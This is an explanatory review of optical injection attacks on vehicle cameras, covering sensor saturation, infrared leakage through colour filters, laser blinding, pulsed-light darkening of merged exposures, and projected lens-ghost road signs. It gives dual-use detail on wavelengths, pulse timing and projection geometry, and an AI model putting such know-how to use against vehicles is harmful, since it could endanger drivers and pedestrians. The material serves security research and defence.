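# Optical injection attacks on vehicle cameras: how laser and LED light can be mistaken for a real signal

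## How a vehicle camera turns light into a recognised sign or signal

An optical injection attack on a vehicle camera shines light into the camera, or onto whatever the camera is facing, to put something false in the image. The light can come from a laser, a projector or a light-emitting diode (LED). Its effects range from glare that hides the road to a coloured dot that software reports as a traffic light. Vehicles rely heavily on cameras to read signals because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record no colour. TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a technical guide from a Japanese self-driving company, describes the camera as the only major sensor on a car that can recognise traffic lights.

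Researchers have long known that a strong light can blind a camera. More recent experiments have used light to make software report a false signal. In 2021 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *I Can See the Light*, used infrared LEDs, which people cannot see, to make a Tesla Model 3 register a red signal that did not exist. In 2022 Yan, Xu and colleagues, in *Rolling Colors*, used lasers to change the colour that recognition software reported for a real traffic light. Both experiments relied on the ordinary steps by which a camera turns light into numbers and software turns the numbers into a label, and neither involved breaking into a computer.

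### From the lamp to the pixel

A vehicle camera's lens focuses light from a green traffic lamp onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells, or pixels. A small part of the light first bounces between the lens surfaces and can land elsewhere on the sensor as a faint false shape, called a lens ghost. A lamp 30 centimetres across and 60 metres away spans about 0.3 degrees, so a camera with 30 pixels per degree records it as a disc roughly nine pixels wide.

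What matters at the sensor is irradiance, the light power arriving per unit of area, in watts per square metre. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, sets out how irradiance becomes a number. During the exposure time a certain count of photons hits each pixel. The pixel converts a share of them into electric charge, and that share is its quantum efficiency, which varies with wavelength. The electronics then amplify the charge and digitise it:

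pixel value = dark value + gain × quantum efficiency × number of photons

The dark value is the small reading that remains with no light. For example, suppose green light with an irradiance of 0.01 watts per square metre falls for 10 milliseconds on a square pixel 3 micrometres wide. EMVA's formula gives about 2,500 photons. With a quantum efficiency of 60%, the pixel collects about 1,500 electrons.

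EMVA's model assumes that twice the light gives twice the signal and that light of different wavelengths adds up. Real sensors depart from this slightly. This addition makes optical injection possible, because a pixel's count of 1,500 electrons cannot be used to tell whether the photons came from a traffic lamp, the sun or a laser.

A pixel's output rises in proportion to the light it receives only until it reaches its highest value, such as 255 on a scale of 0 to 255. The pixel is then saturated, and further light does not change its output. In practice, the output usually reaches its maximum shortly before the pixel is physically full of charge.

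Saturation is common in normal driving. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows it in three collections of driving images. Direct sun washes out parts of the road in two of them, and artificial lights have a similar effect at night in the third. Manufacturers try to raise the light level at which sensors saturate. Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman (2022), in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the dynamic range of leading automotive sensors at 120 decibels, a ratio of about a million to one between the strongest and faintest light they can record. One way to achieve this range is to merge several exposures of the same scene. According to the modulo-imaging paper, such merging is too slow for driving, but Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences along the whole camera chain, report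 that car makers often use high-dynamic-range sensors, some of which instead combine several light-sensitive elements in each pixel. Strong enough light can still saturate these sensors.

### Colour filters

Silicon pixels measure the amount of light that reaches them but not its colour, so camera makers cover them with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which repeats a block of one red, two green and one blue filter. Each pixel therefore measures only one colour, and the image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also balances the colour channels so that white surfaces appear white, and typically reduces noise and corrects colour and tone.

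A green filter blocks most red and blue light. Car cameras receive little light at night, so the industry has developed mosaics that replace some of the coloured filters with clear or paler ones. The chipmaker indie Semiconductor's *Driver Safety and Automation* compares several of them. The letters in their names stand for red (R), green (G), blue (B), clear (C), yellow (Y) and cyan (Cy).

| Mosaic | What it offers | What it costs |
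|---|---|---|
| RGGB (Bayer) | All three primary colours, measured directly | The least light of the five |
| RCCC | The most brightness detail, plus a separate red signal | No means of separating green from blue |
| RCCB | High sensitivity, with green available by subtraction | Weaker separation of signal colours |
| RCCG | Red and green traffic lights stay distinct | Less faithful colour, for want of blue |
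| RYYCy | Yellow road stripes stand out from white ones | Less light than RCCB or RCCG |

This drawback matters most at traffic lights. Funatsu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities*, found that some of these mosaics have difficulty separating yellow signals from red, and proposed changing which wavelengths the red filter passes. Singh, Singh and Singh (2026), in *The GYYCy Color Filter Array*, propose dropping the red filter and computing red as the difference between yellow and green, much as human vision does. They argue that this improves both sensitivity and colour accuracy.

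In an RCCB sensor, saturation can change the colour that the processor calculates. The sensor has no green pixels. Its clear pixels record red, green and blue together, so the processor finds green by subtracting red and blue from the clear value. Suppose a red lamp should give red 200, green 50 and blue 10. The clear pixel reads 260, and the subtraction correctly returns a green of 50. If the red channel stops at 150 while the clear channel keeps its full value, the subtraction returns a green of 100. Red is then only one and a half times as strong as green, instead of four times, so the lamp drifts towards amber. *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022), by the image-testing company Imatest, describes an image, taken without any attack, in which red and yellow lamps were indistinguishable. It traces the fault to a saturated red channel, but Imatest could not tell whether the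 saturation arose in the sensor or in later processing.

### Why near-infrared light shows up as red or magenta

Human vision fades out somewhere beyond 700 nanometres, but silicon responds to light up to about 1,100 nanometres, as Li and colleagues explain. The near-infrared that matters for car cameras runs from roughly 780 to 1,000 nanometres. In a camera meant for photographs, this extra response spoils the colours, so the maker adds an infrared-cut filter, which blocks near-infrared and passes visible light.

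Some car cameras leave out the infrared filter. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, say this lets the sensor gather more light when driving at night. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, also cite cost and note that the filter can make lane markings harder to detect. Some sensor makers have deliberately strengthened the infrared response. Li and colleagues cite one technology, Nyxel, with a quantum efficiency of 70% at 850 nanometres and 50% at 940 nanometres.

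It is hard to establish how many cars on the road lack the filter. Zimmer and colleagues write that most modern vehicles often do without it, and name the Tesla Model 3 and sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes. Sato and colleagues are more cautious, noting that manufacturers seldom publish this information. They name only the Tesla, based on the 2021 experiments by Wang and colleagues. The Model 3 is therefore reasonably well documented, but outsiders can rarely check the design choices behind the claim about most vehicles.

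Near-infrared light has no colour to the human eye, but it appears coloured in the camera's image. The dyes in the filter mosaic separate visible colours well but block infrared poorly, so some of it passes through the red, green and blue filters. The processor then treats this infrared as visible light. Zimmer and colleagues found the largest effect in the red channel, which shifts the resulting colour towards red.

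Colour balancing can make infrared light appear magenta. Suppose infrared adds 50 units to each of the red, green and blue channels, and the processor, set up for daylight, multiplies red by 1.8 and blue by 1.6 to keep white surfaces white. The infrared then comes out as 90 red, 50 green and 80 blue, a shade of magenta. Wang and colleagues photographed infrared LEDs with two Sony sensors and got magenta from both. They attributed this to infrared lying next to red in the spectrum, which would explain the red in the mixture but not the blue. Sato and colleagues' explanation, that infrared leaks through all the filters, accounts for both.

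The exact shade varies. Sato and colleagues mention purple, magenta and orange, and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences to each sensor's spectral sensitivity. None of the reported shades is green, so infrared light can pass for a red lamp far more easily than for a green one.

### Adding light to a pixel

Suppose a pixel in a street scene has values of 40 red, 60 green and 50 blue, a dull grey-green, and someone then adds green light. Each colour filter lets through some light of other colours, so the red, green and blue channels record 10%, 60% and 10% of the added light.

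| Strength of added light | Red | Green | Blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 | Dull grey-green |
| 200 | 60 | 180 | 70 | Green |
| 2,000 | 240 | 255 | 250 | Nearly white |

At strength 200, the light raises red from 40 to 60, green from 60 to 180 and blue from 50 to 70. At strength 2,000, green would reach 1,260, but the channel's maximum is 255. Red and blue rise to 240 and 250, so all three channels are nearly equal. Green reaches its maximum at a strength of 325, and any stronger light only dilutes the colour, so more light does not necessarily make a better imitation.

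This difference would affect recognition software. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which describes a set of labelled driving scenes, includes a simple rule for labelling traffic lamps by hue, brightness and purity of colour. (Engineers usually call purity "saturation", which is unrelated to whether a pixel is full.) The rule agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lamps, and yellow was the main source of error. On its scale of 0 to 255, the pixel at strength 200 has a purity of 170, far above the minimum of 40 for green. The pixel at strength 2,000 still has a green hue, but its purity is only 15, which is too pale to count as any signal colour. A neural network has no such explicit threshold, so the rule is only a guide to how other software would behave.

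In tests with a real camera, Yan and colleagues overexposed the image with a laser strong enough to saturate all three colour channels. A weaker red laser raised the red channel much more than the others and tinted the image.

Genuine lamps can also saturate a camera's pixels. *Citizen Science to Assess Light Pollution with Mobile Phones* (2022), a project that gathered photographs of street lighting, found that the pixels on the lamp itself were often saturated. The project's software discarded them and took the colour from the glow around the lamp. It is therefore normal for a real light at night to have a pale centre inside a coloured halo, and a white centre alone would not distinguish a false light with the same structure.

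The camera's automatic exposure also adjusts how long the pixels collect light, and often the amplification, to keep the image neither too dark nor too bright. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) reviews the usual methods. Some try to bring the average brightness to a target, others count the very bright and very dark pixels, and newer ones made for robots and cars search for the setting that keeps edges sharpest. Nearly all of them produce one setting for the whole image at any instant.

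If the camera cuts its exposure to a fifth, the nearly white pixel from the earlier example becomes strongly green again. The street scene now contributes 8 red, 12 green and 10 blue, and the added light contributes 40, 240 and 40, for a total of 48, 252 and 50. Everything else in the picture also becomes five times darker. Whether the exposure falls that far depends on how the camera weights different parts of the image, and a lamp nine pixels wide hardly changes an average taken over millions of pixels.

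Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues observed automatic exposure adjustment when they placed spinning displays of infrared LEDs in front of road signs. The camera lowered its exposure when the display was larger. After dark it adjusted for the dim surroundings, and the glare around the LEDs grew stronger. The same source can therefore look quite different in the same camera's images at noon and at midnight, so a result from one lighting condition needs to be tested before it is applied to another.

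Yan and colleagues found that when a laser covers only part of the image, the camera's colour balancing can shift the colours in the rest of it, although they expected the change to be mild.

### Rolling shutters and flickering lamps

A camera sensor with a rolling shutter exposes the rows of an image one after another, from top to bottom, so it captures the last row slightly later than the first. A global shutter exposes every row at once. Yan and colleagues found that most vehicle cameras use rolling shutters, including Tesla's and a model recommended for Apollo, the open driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

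Ordinary lighting makes the delay visible. If a sensor has 1,080 rows and reads them in 30 milliseconds, it reads 36 rows per millisecond. A lamp on 50-hertz mains power brightens twice in each cycle, or 100 times a second, so its peaks come 10 milliseconds apart. The sensor reads 360 rows in that time, so an image of a wall lit by this lamp has three bright bands 360 rows apart, although the wall looks evenly lit to the eye. With a global shutter, the bands disappear, but the whole image may brighten and dim from frame to frame, an effect Imatest compares to breathing.

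Bands from mains lighting are easy to remove, because they vanish if every row collects light for exactly 10 milliseconds, or a whole multiple of that, so that each row catches the same amount. LEDs are harder. Their makers usually control brightness by switching them on and off very quickly, and Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) explain in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that designers can choose almost any rate above 90 times a second, the limit that keeps people from seeing flicker. Small differences in this rate have large effects. A camera taking 30 frames a second records an LED pulsing at 180 hertz as steady, but at 180.5 hertz the same LED appears to swell and fade once every two seconds, close to the rhythm of a turn signal.

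A camera can also miss a pulsing light altogether. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamp and exposure. In one, the lamp pulsed 70 times a second and was lit for a tenth of each cycle, while the camera exposed for 5 milliseconds. Many exposures fell entirely between pulses. By simple arithmetic, an exposure that short overlaps a pulse only about 45% of the time. An exposure of at least 11 milliseconds would include a pulse from any lamp that pulses 90 or more times a second. But a long exposure in daylight saturates pixels, so TIER IV favours sensors whose pixels can hold more charge.

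Engineers encountered this flicker as a nuisance in normal traffic, where a green light may be missing from one frame and present in the next. Any light that changes faster than the sensor reads a frame, including a laser, can appear in some rows of the image but not others.

### Detection and classification

Once the image is ready, software performs detection and classification. Detection finds where an object is, usually by drawing a box around it. Classification identifies what the object is, such as a red light, a stop sign or a 50 speed limit sign.

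Apollo detects traffic lights and classifies their colour in separate steps, as Yan and colleagues describe. One neural network draws a box around each light, and a second scores each box for red, yellow, green and black, where black means unlit or uncertain. The highest-scoring colour becomes the light's status if its score passes a set threshold. Otherwise, the status is black. Other systems detect and classify lights in one pass, treating "red light" and "green light" as different kinds of object.

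Systems that recognise road signs also use either one stage or two. In a single-stage system, one network both finds and names the signs. Sato and colleagues explain that this needs less computing but works poorly when there are many sign types, and they cite a collection with 314 types. It suits driver-assistance systems that need to read only a few kinds of sign. A two-stage system first finds anything that looks like a sign, then crops it out of the image and passes the crop to a separate classifier.

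Because detection and classification are separate steps, light that tints a traffic lamp may change the classifier's output, but only if the detector still finds the lamp. If the interference is so crude that the detector draws no box, the classifier has no input and the software reports no traffic light.

Software also differs in which image features it uses. Traffic lights convey most of their information through colour, but signs also have shapes and symbols, and some products do not use sign colour. *bAdvertisement* (2022) projected signs in correct and incorrect colours onto a white screen in front of a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, which accepted them all as real. A coloured tint alone would probably have little effect on such a camera, but a false outline might have a large one.

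After labelling a sign or signal in one image, many systems compare successive frames, and some check the result against a map or other sensors before the vehicle responds.

### Kinds of attack

Researchers classify these attacks in different ways. The 2024 survey by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues groups them mostly by method, so its "targeted light" class includes both lasers that blind a camera and lasers aimed at a traffic light to change the label the software gives it. These attacks have very different consequences for a car, and classifying them by their effect on the software separates them.

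A creation attack makes software report an object that does not exist, such as a red light on an empty stretch of road. An alteration attack makes it report a real object as something else, such as a red light as a green one. A blinding attack makes all or part of the image useless. In a hiding attack, as Zimmer and colleagues define it, the detector fails to report a real sign. The rest of the image can remain usable.

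Blinding the camera takes the least precision, because the attacker only has to saturate the sensor, but it is also easier for the vehicle to notice. Yan and colleagues observe that a car with a map can tell that an expected traffic light is missing and can slow down or stop. This check doesn't catch an attack that changes only the light's colour, because the software still finds a light where it expects one.

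In an untargeted alteration attack, any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack is much harder because it has to produce one chosen label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the software gave the false result, and each study has its own definition of that result. A rate of 90% for "anything except a stop sign" is therefore a weaker finding than 90% for "speed limit 50".

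An attacker can shine light straight into the lens or onto an object in the scene that reflects it to the camera. Direct light arrives with little loss and may spread inside the lens. But, as Sato and colleagues stress, the attacker must keep the source aimed at a small target that moves and vibrates with the car. A road sign stands still, and light cast on it reaches every camera that has the sign in view.

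An attacker's light reflected off a surface adds to the daylight the surface already reflects, which limits how much it can change the image. If a patch of a white sign reads 200 out of 255 in the sun, added light can raise the reading by at most 55, compared with 235 if the same patch reads 20 at dusk. According to Sato and colleagues, earlier attacks with projected light and shadows succeeded only under particular lighting, such as at night.

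## Light that blinds or degrades a camera

The first published experiments on vehicle cameras were attempts to blind them, not to imitate a signal. The results varied with the camera and the light's wavelength. More recent experiments have used pulsed light to disrupt cameras that merge several exposures into one picture.

### The first experiments

For *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues shone several kinds of light at a Mobileye C2-270. This driver-assistance camera sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles too close ahead. They ran all the tests indoors, at two metres or less, in a dark room and in a lit one. They counted how many pixels the image had at each brightness level, with the light off and with it on, and calculated the correlation between the two counts. A correlation of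 1 means the light changed nothing, while a value near 0 means the two images had almost nothing in common.

A red laser pointed into the lens gave a correlation of 0.152 and hid the test pattern. In the lit room, a white LED at full power gave 0.400 from half a metre and 0.927 from two metres. The effect of the near-infrared LEDs depended much more on the room's lighting. With a 940-nanometre array, the correlation never fell below 0.832 in the lit room but fell to 0.069 in the dark one. An ultraviolet LED had a strong effect only at close range in the dark.

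Petit and colleagues concluded that steady near-infrared light did not fully blind the camera. It could still hide an object, they add, because the Mobileye no longer recognised a vehicle with several near-infrared LEDs mounted on it.

They also measured how long the camera's automatic exposure took to adapt when a light came on suddenly. A black curtain behind the light made the camera as sensitive as possible. The image began to recover in less than two seconds with the white LED and in about one to six seconds with the infrared LEDs. It did not recover with the red laser, so the team recorded the blinding time as infinite.

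Later surveys have repeated these figures loosely. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, write that the camera never recovered from the laser and took more than five seconds to recover from the LEDs. The measured effects were milder. In the infrared run that Petit and colleagues describe in detail, the camera was blinded for 5.3 seconds because the LEDs were on for about five seconds, and the image returned to normal 0.3 seconds after they went off. The infinite time for the laser appears to mean that the exposure control could not adapt to the beam, since the team elsewhere calls the laser's effect temporary and reports no damage.

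In a test closer to real driving, the team played dashcam footage on a tablet in front of the Mobileye while a simulator reported a speed of 130 kilometres per hour. The Mobileye detected the vehicle ahead until the laser came on, and then its display went blank. This would be much harder to repeat on a road, where a person would have to keep a beam about 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre on a moving car's camera lens about 5 millimetres across. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors but did not test this.

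In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu attacked the sensors of several cars, including a Tesla Model S. Their results on the Tesla concern its radar and ultrasonic sensors. They tested a camera only on a bench, facing a calibration board one metre away, and did not name the camera's model. A visible LED washed out the centre of the image when aimed at the board and blinded the camera completely when aimed at the lens. A red laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but blinded the camera for about three seconds when aimed at the lens.

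A few seconds of direct laser exposure at close range also permanently damaged the camera's sensor. A dark curve remained in the image after the laser was turned off, and removing it would have required replacing the sensor. Neither study reports permanent damage from an LED.

An 850-nanometre infrared LED had no effect on this camera, a result Yan, Xu and Liu attribute to its filters. The Mobileye had responded to the same wavelength. The lamps and set-ups differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they fit the expectation that an infrared-cut filter largely determines whether infrared light can blind a camera.

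Researchers now use laser blinding to test defences. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one such attack on the depth camera of a small test vehicle, meant to impair its obstacle detection and braking. The experiment supplied data for software that checks for abnormal vehicle behaviour.

### Why pulsed light can darken a merged picture

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) found that pulsed light can darken an image, whereas strong light normally brightens it. Their attack, FLASH, works on some cameras that take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. These cameras use short exposures to keep detail in bright areas and long ones to keep detail in dark areas. Merging them correctly depends on the lighting staying the same throughout. With pulsed light, one exposure may catch a pulse that another misses, and a long exposure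 is more likely to catch one. Engineers already knew that ordinary LED flicker can disrupt the merging in this way.

Suppose a camera at night takes one exposure of 50 milliseconds and another of 1 millisecond. A patch of road reads 40 in the long exposure. The short exposure collects a fiftieth as much light, 0.8, which the camera records as 0 or 1. The software normally uses the long exposure for the road, but if a pulse saturates that exposure, the software may discard it and use the short one instead. It can multiply the short reading by 50 to compensate for the shorter exposure, but a reading of 0 stays 0 and a reading of 1 is mostly noise.

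A steady light reaches the short exposure too, so the same patch might read 30 there instead of 0 or 1, and the merged picture comes out bright.

Domeke and colleagues also describe what happens if the software keeps the affected exposure. Many merging methods divide each reading by its exposure time and take a weighted average. The result is then too high:

estimated brightness = true brightness + (weight of the affected exposure ÷ sum of all weights) × added brightness

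If the camera weights three exposures equally and one of them caught a pulse, a third of the added brightness enters the estimate. The camera then compresses the brightness range to fit an ordinary image, and may darken the whole picture as if the scene had become brighter. But a steady light would raise the estimate even more, so this mechanism alone does not explain why pulses can darken a picture that steady light brightens. The discarded exposure is the better explanation. Commercial cameras do not provide access to their separate exposures, so the team could not confirm either mechanism in them.

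The attack applies only to cameras that take exposures one after another. Domeke and colleagues do not expect it to work unchanged on sensors that record bright and dark detail at the same time, such as those with split pixels. Car makers use both kinds, so the result cannot be generalized to all vehicle cameras.

### Results on eight cameras

Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms, only one of which, the comma 3X, is a driving device. They placed the other seven indoors in low light, two metres from the lamp, and recorded footage from each with no added light, with continuous light, with flashes at random frequencies and with the FLASH pulses. A frame counts as extremely darkened if it is at least 80% darker than the matching frame in the comparison recording.

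| Camera | Extreme darkening, compared with continuous light | Extreme darkening, compared with random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% of frames | 24.9% | Some frames nearly black |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro (security camera) | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Some frames dark |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (does not merge exposures) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
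| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than continuous light, slightly darker than random flashing |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |

The two highest figures, 50.0% and 33.7%, do not measure how much darker the pictures were than the untouched scene. On the Wyze camera, the night scene without added light had a median brightness of 11.2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Continuous light raised this to 68.2 and random flashing to 81.5, while the FLASH pulses lowered it to 9.0, about a fifth darker than the original scene. By these measurements, even an untouched frame would count as extremely darkened compared with the continuous-light recording.

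The picture was darker with a lamp shining at the camera than with no lamp. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten FLASH trials, as it does when visibility is low. It did so in none of the ten trials with continuous light or the ten with random flashing.

The iPhone was less consistent. Half its frames were extremely dark compared with continuous light, yet its median frame was more than three times as bright, so its video evidently jumped between very bright and nearly black frames.

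The continuous light had the same measured brightness at the camera as the FLASH source, so the amount of light alone cannot explain the dark frames. The random flashing tests whether any flicker would also cause them. For the Wyze camera, the rate barely changed between the two comparisons, which is good evidence that the rhythm of the pulses mattered. For the iPhone, the rate fell by half, so flashing in general may account for part of the effect.

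Neither control proves that merging exposures caused the darkening. The Raspberry Pi HQ camera used a single exposure, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under continuous light, and 30.3% were at least 50% darker than under random flashing. Domeke and colleagues accept that strong pulsed light can disturb cameras that do not merge exposures, but point out that the most extreme darkening occurred in cameras that do, or probably do. That pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample was only seven cameras of different makes.

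Surrounding light greatly weakened the effect. In the team's simulations, the picture became up to 80% darker at night but changed by less than about 8% in daylight, even at the closest distance. The effect also dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. With the real iPhone, the pulses changed the median brightness by about 60 units in complete darkness and about 6 in dim indoor light.

### The test with OpenPilot

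The comma 3X runs OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Domeke and colleagues tested the device outdoors in a parked car, with the lamp three metres straight ahead at camera height. They chose this position because their earlier tests suggested it would favour the attack.

With the lamp on, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23 of the 100 frames, but in the median frame it was more than three times as bright. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background, relative to variation in the image, fell by 90.8%. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter in every frame. Glare and lens flare spoiled parts of these frames, and a dark horizontal band crossed the road in some of them.

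OpenPilot's display also changed under the pulsed light. It had shown a green path on the empty road and a red, blocked path when an object stood ahead, but now it showed neither. The team could not examine the software's internal decisions, so the missing path does not establish that OpenPilot failed to detect the object. The stationary test also did not show how the car would have steered or braked.

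This experiment also lacked the controls that strengthen the indoor results, and its only comparison was with the lamp switched off. An equally bright steady lamp three metres from the camera might have produced much of the same glare and perhaps the same blank display. The test shows that a strong pulsed light can degrade this camera's video at close range, but it provides little evidence that merged exposures caused this.

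### Blinding compared with imitation

An attacker needs only enough light to blind a camera. Imitating a traffic light also requires a suitable colour and shape in a plausible part of the image, at a brightness the software will accept. Yan, Xu and Liu considered such imitation "extremely difficult" for cameras in 2016, although they had produced false readings from ultrasonic sensors and radar. Those sensors send out a signal and wait for its echo, which gives an attacker a known signal to copy, whereas a camera sends out nothing. Later experiments with infrared LEDs and lasers nevertheless produced false traffic signals.

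Attacks on lidar involve a similar trade-off between ease and stealth. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes blinding a lidar as straightforward but usually detectable, because the number of measured points changes abruptly. The effect ends when the interfering light stops. False lidar points are harder to notice but require precise aim and timing.

Blinding a camera produces similar warning signs. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) explain in *They See Me Rollin'* that the image changes suddenly and the automatic exposure has to drop sharply. Even simple software can check for both. In bright surroundings, the light often wipes out only one area of the image and leaves much of the rest usable.

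Subtler degradation is harder to detect. Köhler and colleagues used a flickering laser to add stripes to images from rolling-shutter cameras. In partly simulated tests, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detection software had found, while common measures of image distortion changed little. The FLASH recordings raise a similar problem, because a vehicle may keep using a damaged video stream that arrives in the correct format and triggers no fault warning. Software could compare the exposures before merging them and reject the one that does not fit.

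A vehicle that detects poor visibility must respond to it safely. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported on a US safety investigation into nine Tesla crashes, one of them fatal, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*. In these crashes, the "Full Self-Driving" system was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. The investigators are also examining a 2024 change that turned the system's degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

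An attempt to imitate a signal can easily blind the camera instead if the light is too strong. In the earlier example, green light was added to a dull pixel. If that light comes from a source too small to fill a pixel and has a strength of 200 when the car is 40 metres away, the pixel looks green. At 20 metres the lens collects four times as much light, and the strength of 800 saturates the green channel and makes the colour paler. At 10 metres the strength is 3,200, which saturates all three channels and turns the pixel white.

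Automatic exposure would do little to prevent this, because the light is so small. If the light also scatters in the lens, the white area can spread over nearby objects, including a real traffic light. The software then has no false signal to accept and may fail to detect the real one. This follows from how pixels saturate, but the blinding studies did not test it directly. A light that is too weak also fails to produce a false signal, because it leaves the image almost unchanged.

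## Projected images that appear as lens ghosts

Unlike simple glare, a false road sign needs a recognisable shape. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) produced one in *GhostImage* by shining a projector at a camera so that part of the projected picture appeared inside a lens ghost. In one of their photographs, a stop sign floats in a scene that contains no sign, and the widely used object detector YOLOv3 labels it a stop sign. The image forms only inside the camera, so people nearby can't see it as they could a picture projected onto a road or billboard.

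The team tested both creation and alteration attacks. All the road-sign tests were targeted, so an attempt counted as a success only if the software reported the sign the team had chosen.

### Why a projector cannot cover another object

Where light lands on a camera's sensor depends on the direction it comes from, so light from a stop sign and light from a projector at the kerb land in different places. Whatever the projector shows, the camera records it at the projector's position in the image, usually as a bright patch. To put that patch over the stop sign, an attacker would have to place the projector in line with the sign, where it would block the camera's view of the sign.

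Man and colleagues prove that an extra lens in front of the camera does not solve this problem. Suppose the light source sits just above the sign, at the same distance from the extra lens. The lens magnifies everything at that distance by the same factor, so if it makes the sign look twice as tall, it also doubles the gap between the sign and the light. The camera's own lens then scales the sign and the gap equally, so the sign and the light stay apart in the image.

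This proof applies to light that follows its intended path through the glass. The attack relies on the small share that does not.

### How a ghost carries a pattern

Light that forms a ghost has bounced off at least two lens surfaces, first backwards and then forwards. If each surface reflected 1% of the light, a ray that bounced twice would arrive with a ten-thousandth of its original strength. Ghosts are therefore too faint to notice unless a strong source, such as the sun or a bright lamp, shines into the lens. A camera lens has many surfaces, so one source often produces several ghosts.

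A ghost usually appears away from its source in the image. The two lie on a straight line through the image's centre, often on opposite sides of it, so a ghost may move right when the source moves left. The source can also be outside the frame. An attacker can therefore make a ghost overlap a sign in the image without the projector blocking the sign.

An ordinary lamp produces a ghost of one colour in the shape of the aperture, the opening that lets light through the lens, so a six-sided aperture gives a hexagon. A projector sends different colours in slightly different directions, so its picture spreads across the front of the lens. Light that enters the lens at different points reaches different points in the ghost, which shows a small, blurred piece of the picture.

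Research on thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, appears to contradict this. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a ghost in a thermal camera keeps the shape of the heat source, so a person-shaped source leaves a person-shaped ghost. They write that ghosts in ordinary colour cameras do not keep such structure, and attribute the difference to thermal cameras' round apertures and special lens materials.

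The photographs in *GhostImage* nevertheless show a recognisable sign inside a colour camera's ghost. Both findings are probably correct, because the light sources differ. Every part of a shaped lamp lights the whole lens, so the lamp's shape blurs into the outline of the aperture. A projector sends a different part of its picture to each point on the lens, so some of the pattern survives.

### How automatic exposure darkens the real scene

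A projector can only add light, so it cannot directly darken the white letters on a stop sign. It can darken them indirectly, through the camera's automatic exposure. Man and colleagues measured this with a sheet of white paper on a blackboard, away from the ghost. The paper's brightness followed a simple ratio:

remaining brightness of the scene = ambient light ÷ (ambient light + injected light)

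They measured both ambient and projector light in lux, a unit for the light arriving per unit of area, weighted to match human vision. In a room with 300 lux of ambient light, 300 lux from a projector would halve the brightness of the scene. The same projector light would leave the scene at 93% of its original brightness at dusk, with 4,000 lux of ambient light, and at 99% at noon, with 40,000 lux.

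This reduction also dims the ghost, but the ghost's light increases with the projector's strength. In the team's formula, the ghost's brightness therefore rises towards a limit as the scene fades towards black.

| Injected light compared with ambient light | Brightness of the scene | Brightness of the ghost, as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One third as much | 75% | 25% |
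| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as much | 25% | 75% |

Lower exposure helps the attacker by keeping pixels from saturating. It does not make the ghost stronger relative to the scene, because it reduces both by the same factor. Suppose a white part of a sign reads 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the ghost would add 100. The camera records 255 instead of 300 and loses almost half of the ghost's contribution. If the exposure halves, the sign contributes 100 and the ghost 50, so the camera records the full total of 150.

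The ratio describes how one camera behaved in the laboratory, and cameras that set their exposure differently may darken the scene less.

### Why resolution limits range

A projected picture spreads out as it travels. Only the part that lands on a small, fixed area at the camera can enter a given ghost. For the main test camera, Man and colleagues put this area at 1.56 square millimetres, equal to a square about 1.25 millimetres wide. The amount of detail in the ghost follows from a comparison of areas:

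pattern cells in the ghost = cells in the whole picture × (area that feeds the ghost ÷ area of the whole picture at the camera)

A cell here is one pixel of the projector's picture, which usually covers several pixels in the camera's image. Doubling the distance between the projector and the camera doubles the projected picture's width and height, so the ghost contains a quarter as many cells. A pattern of 32 by 32 cells (1,024) at one metre becomes 16 by 16 (256) at two metres.

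The team used grids of 8 by 8 at three metres, 4 by 4 at four metres and 2 by 2 at five metres. They say these sizes come from the formula, but starting from 32 by 32 at one metre, it gives 8 by 8 at four metres and about 6 by 6 at five, which are much finer than the grids they used.

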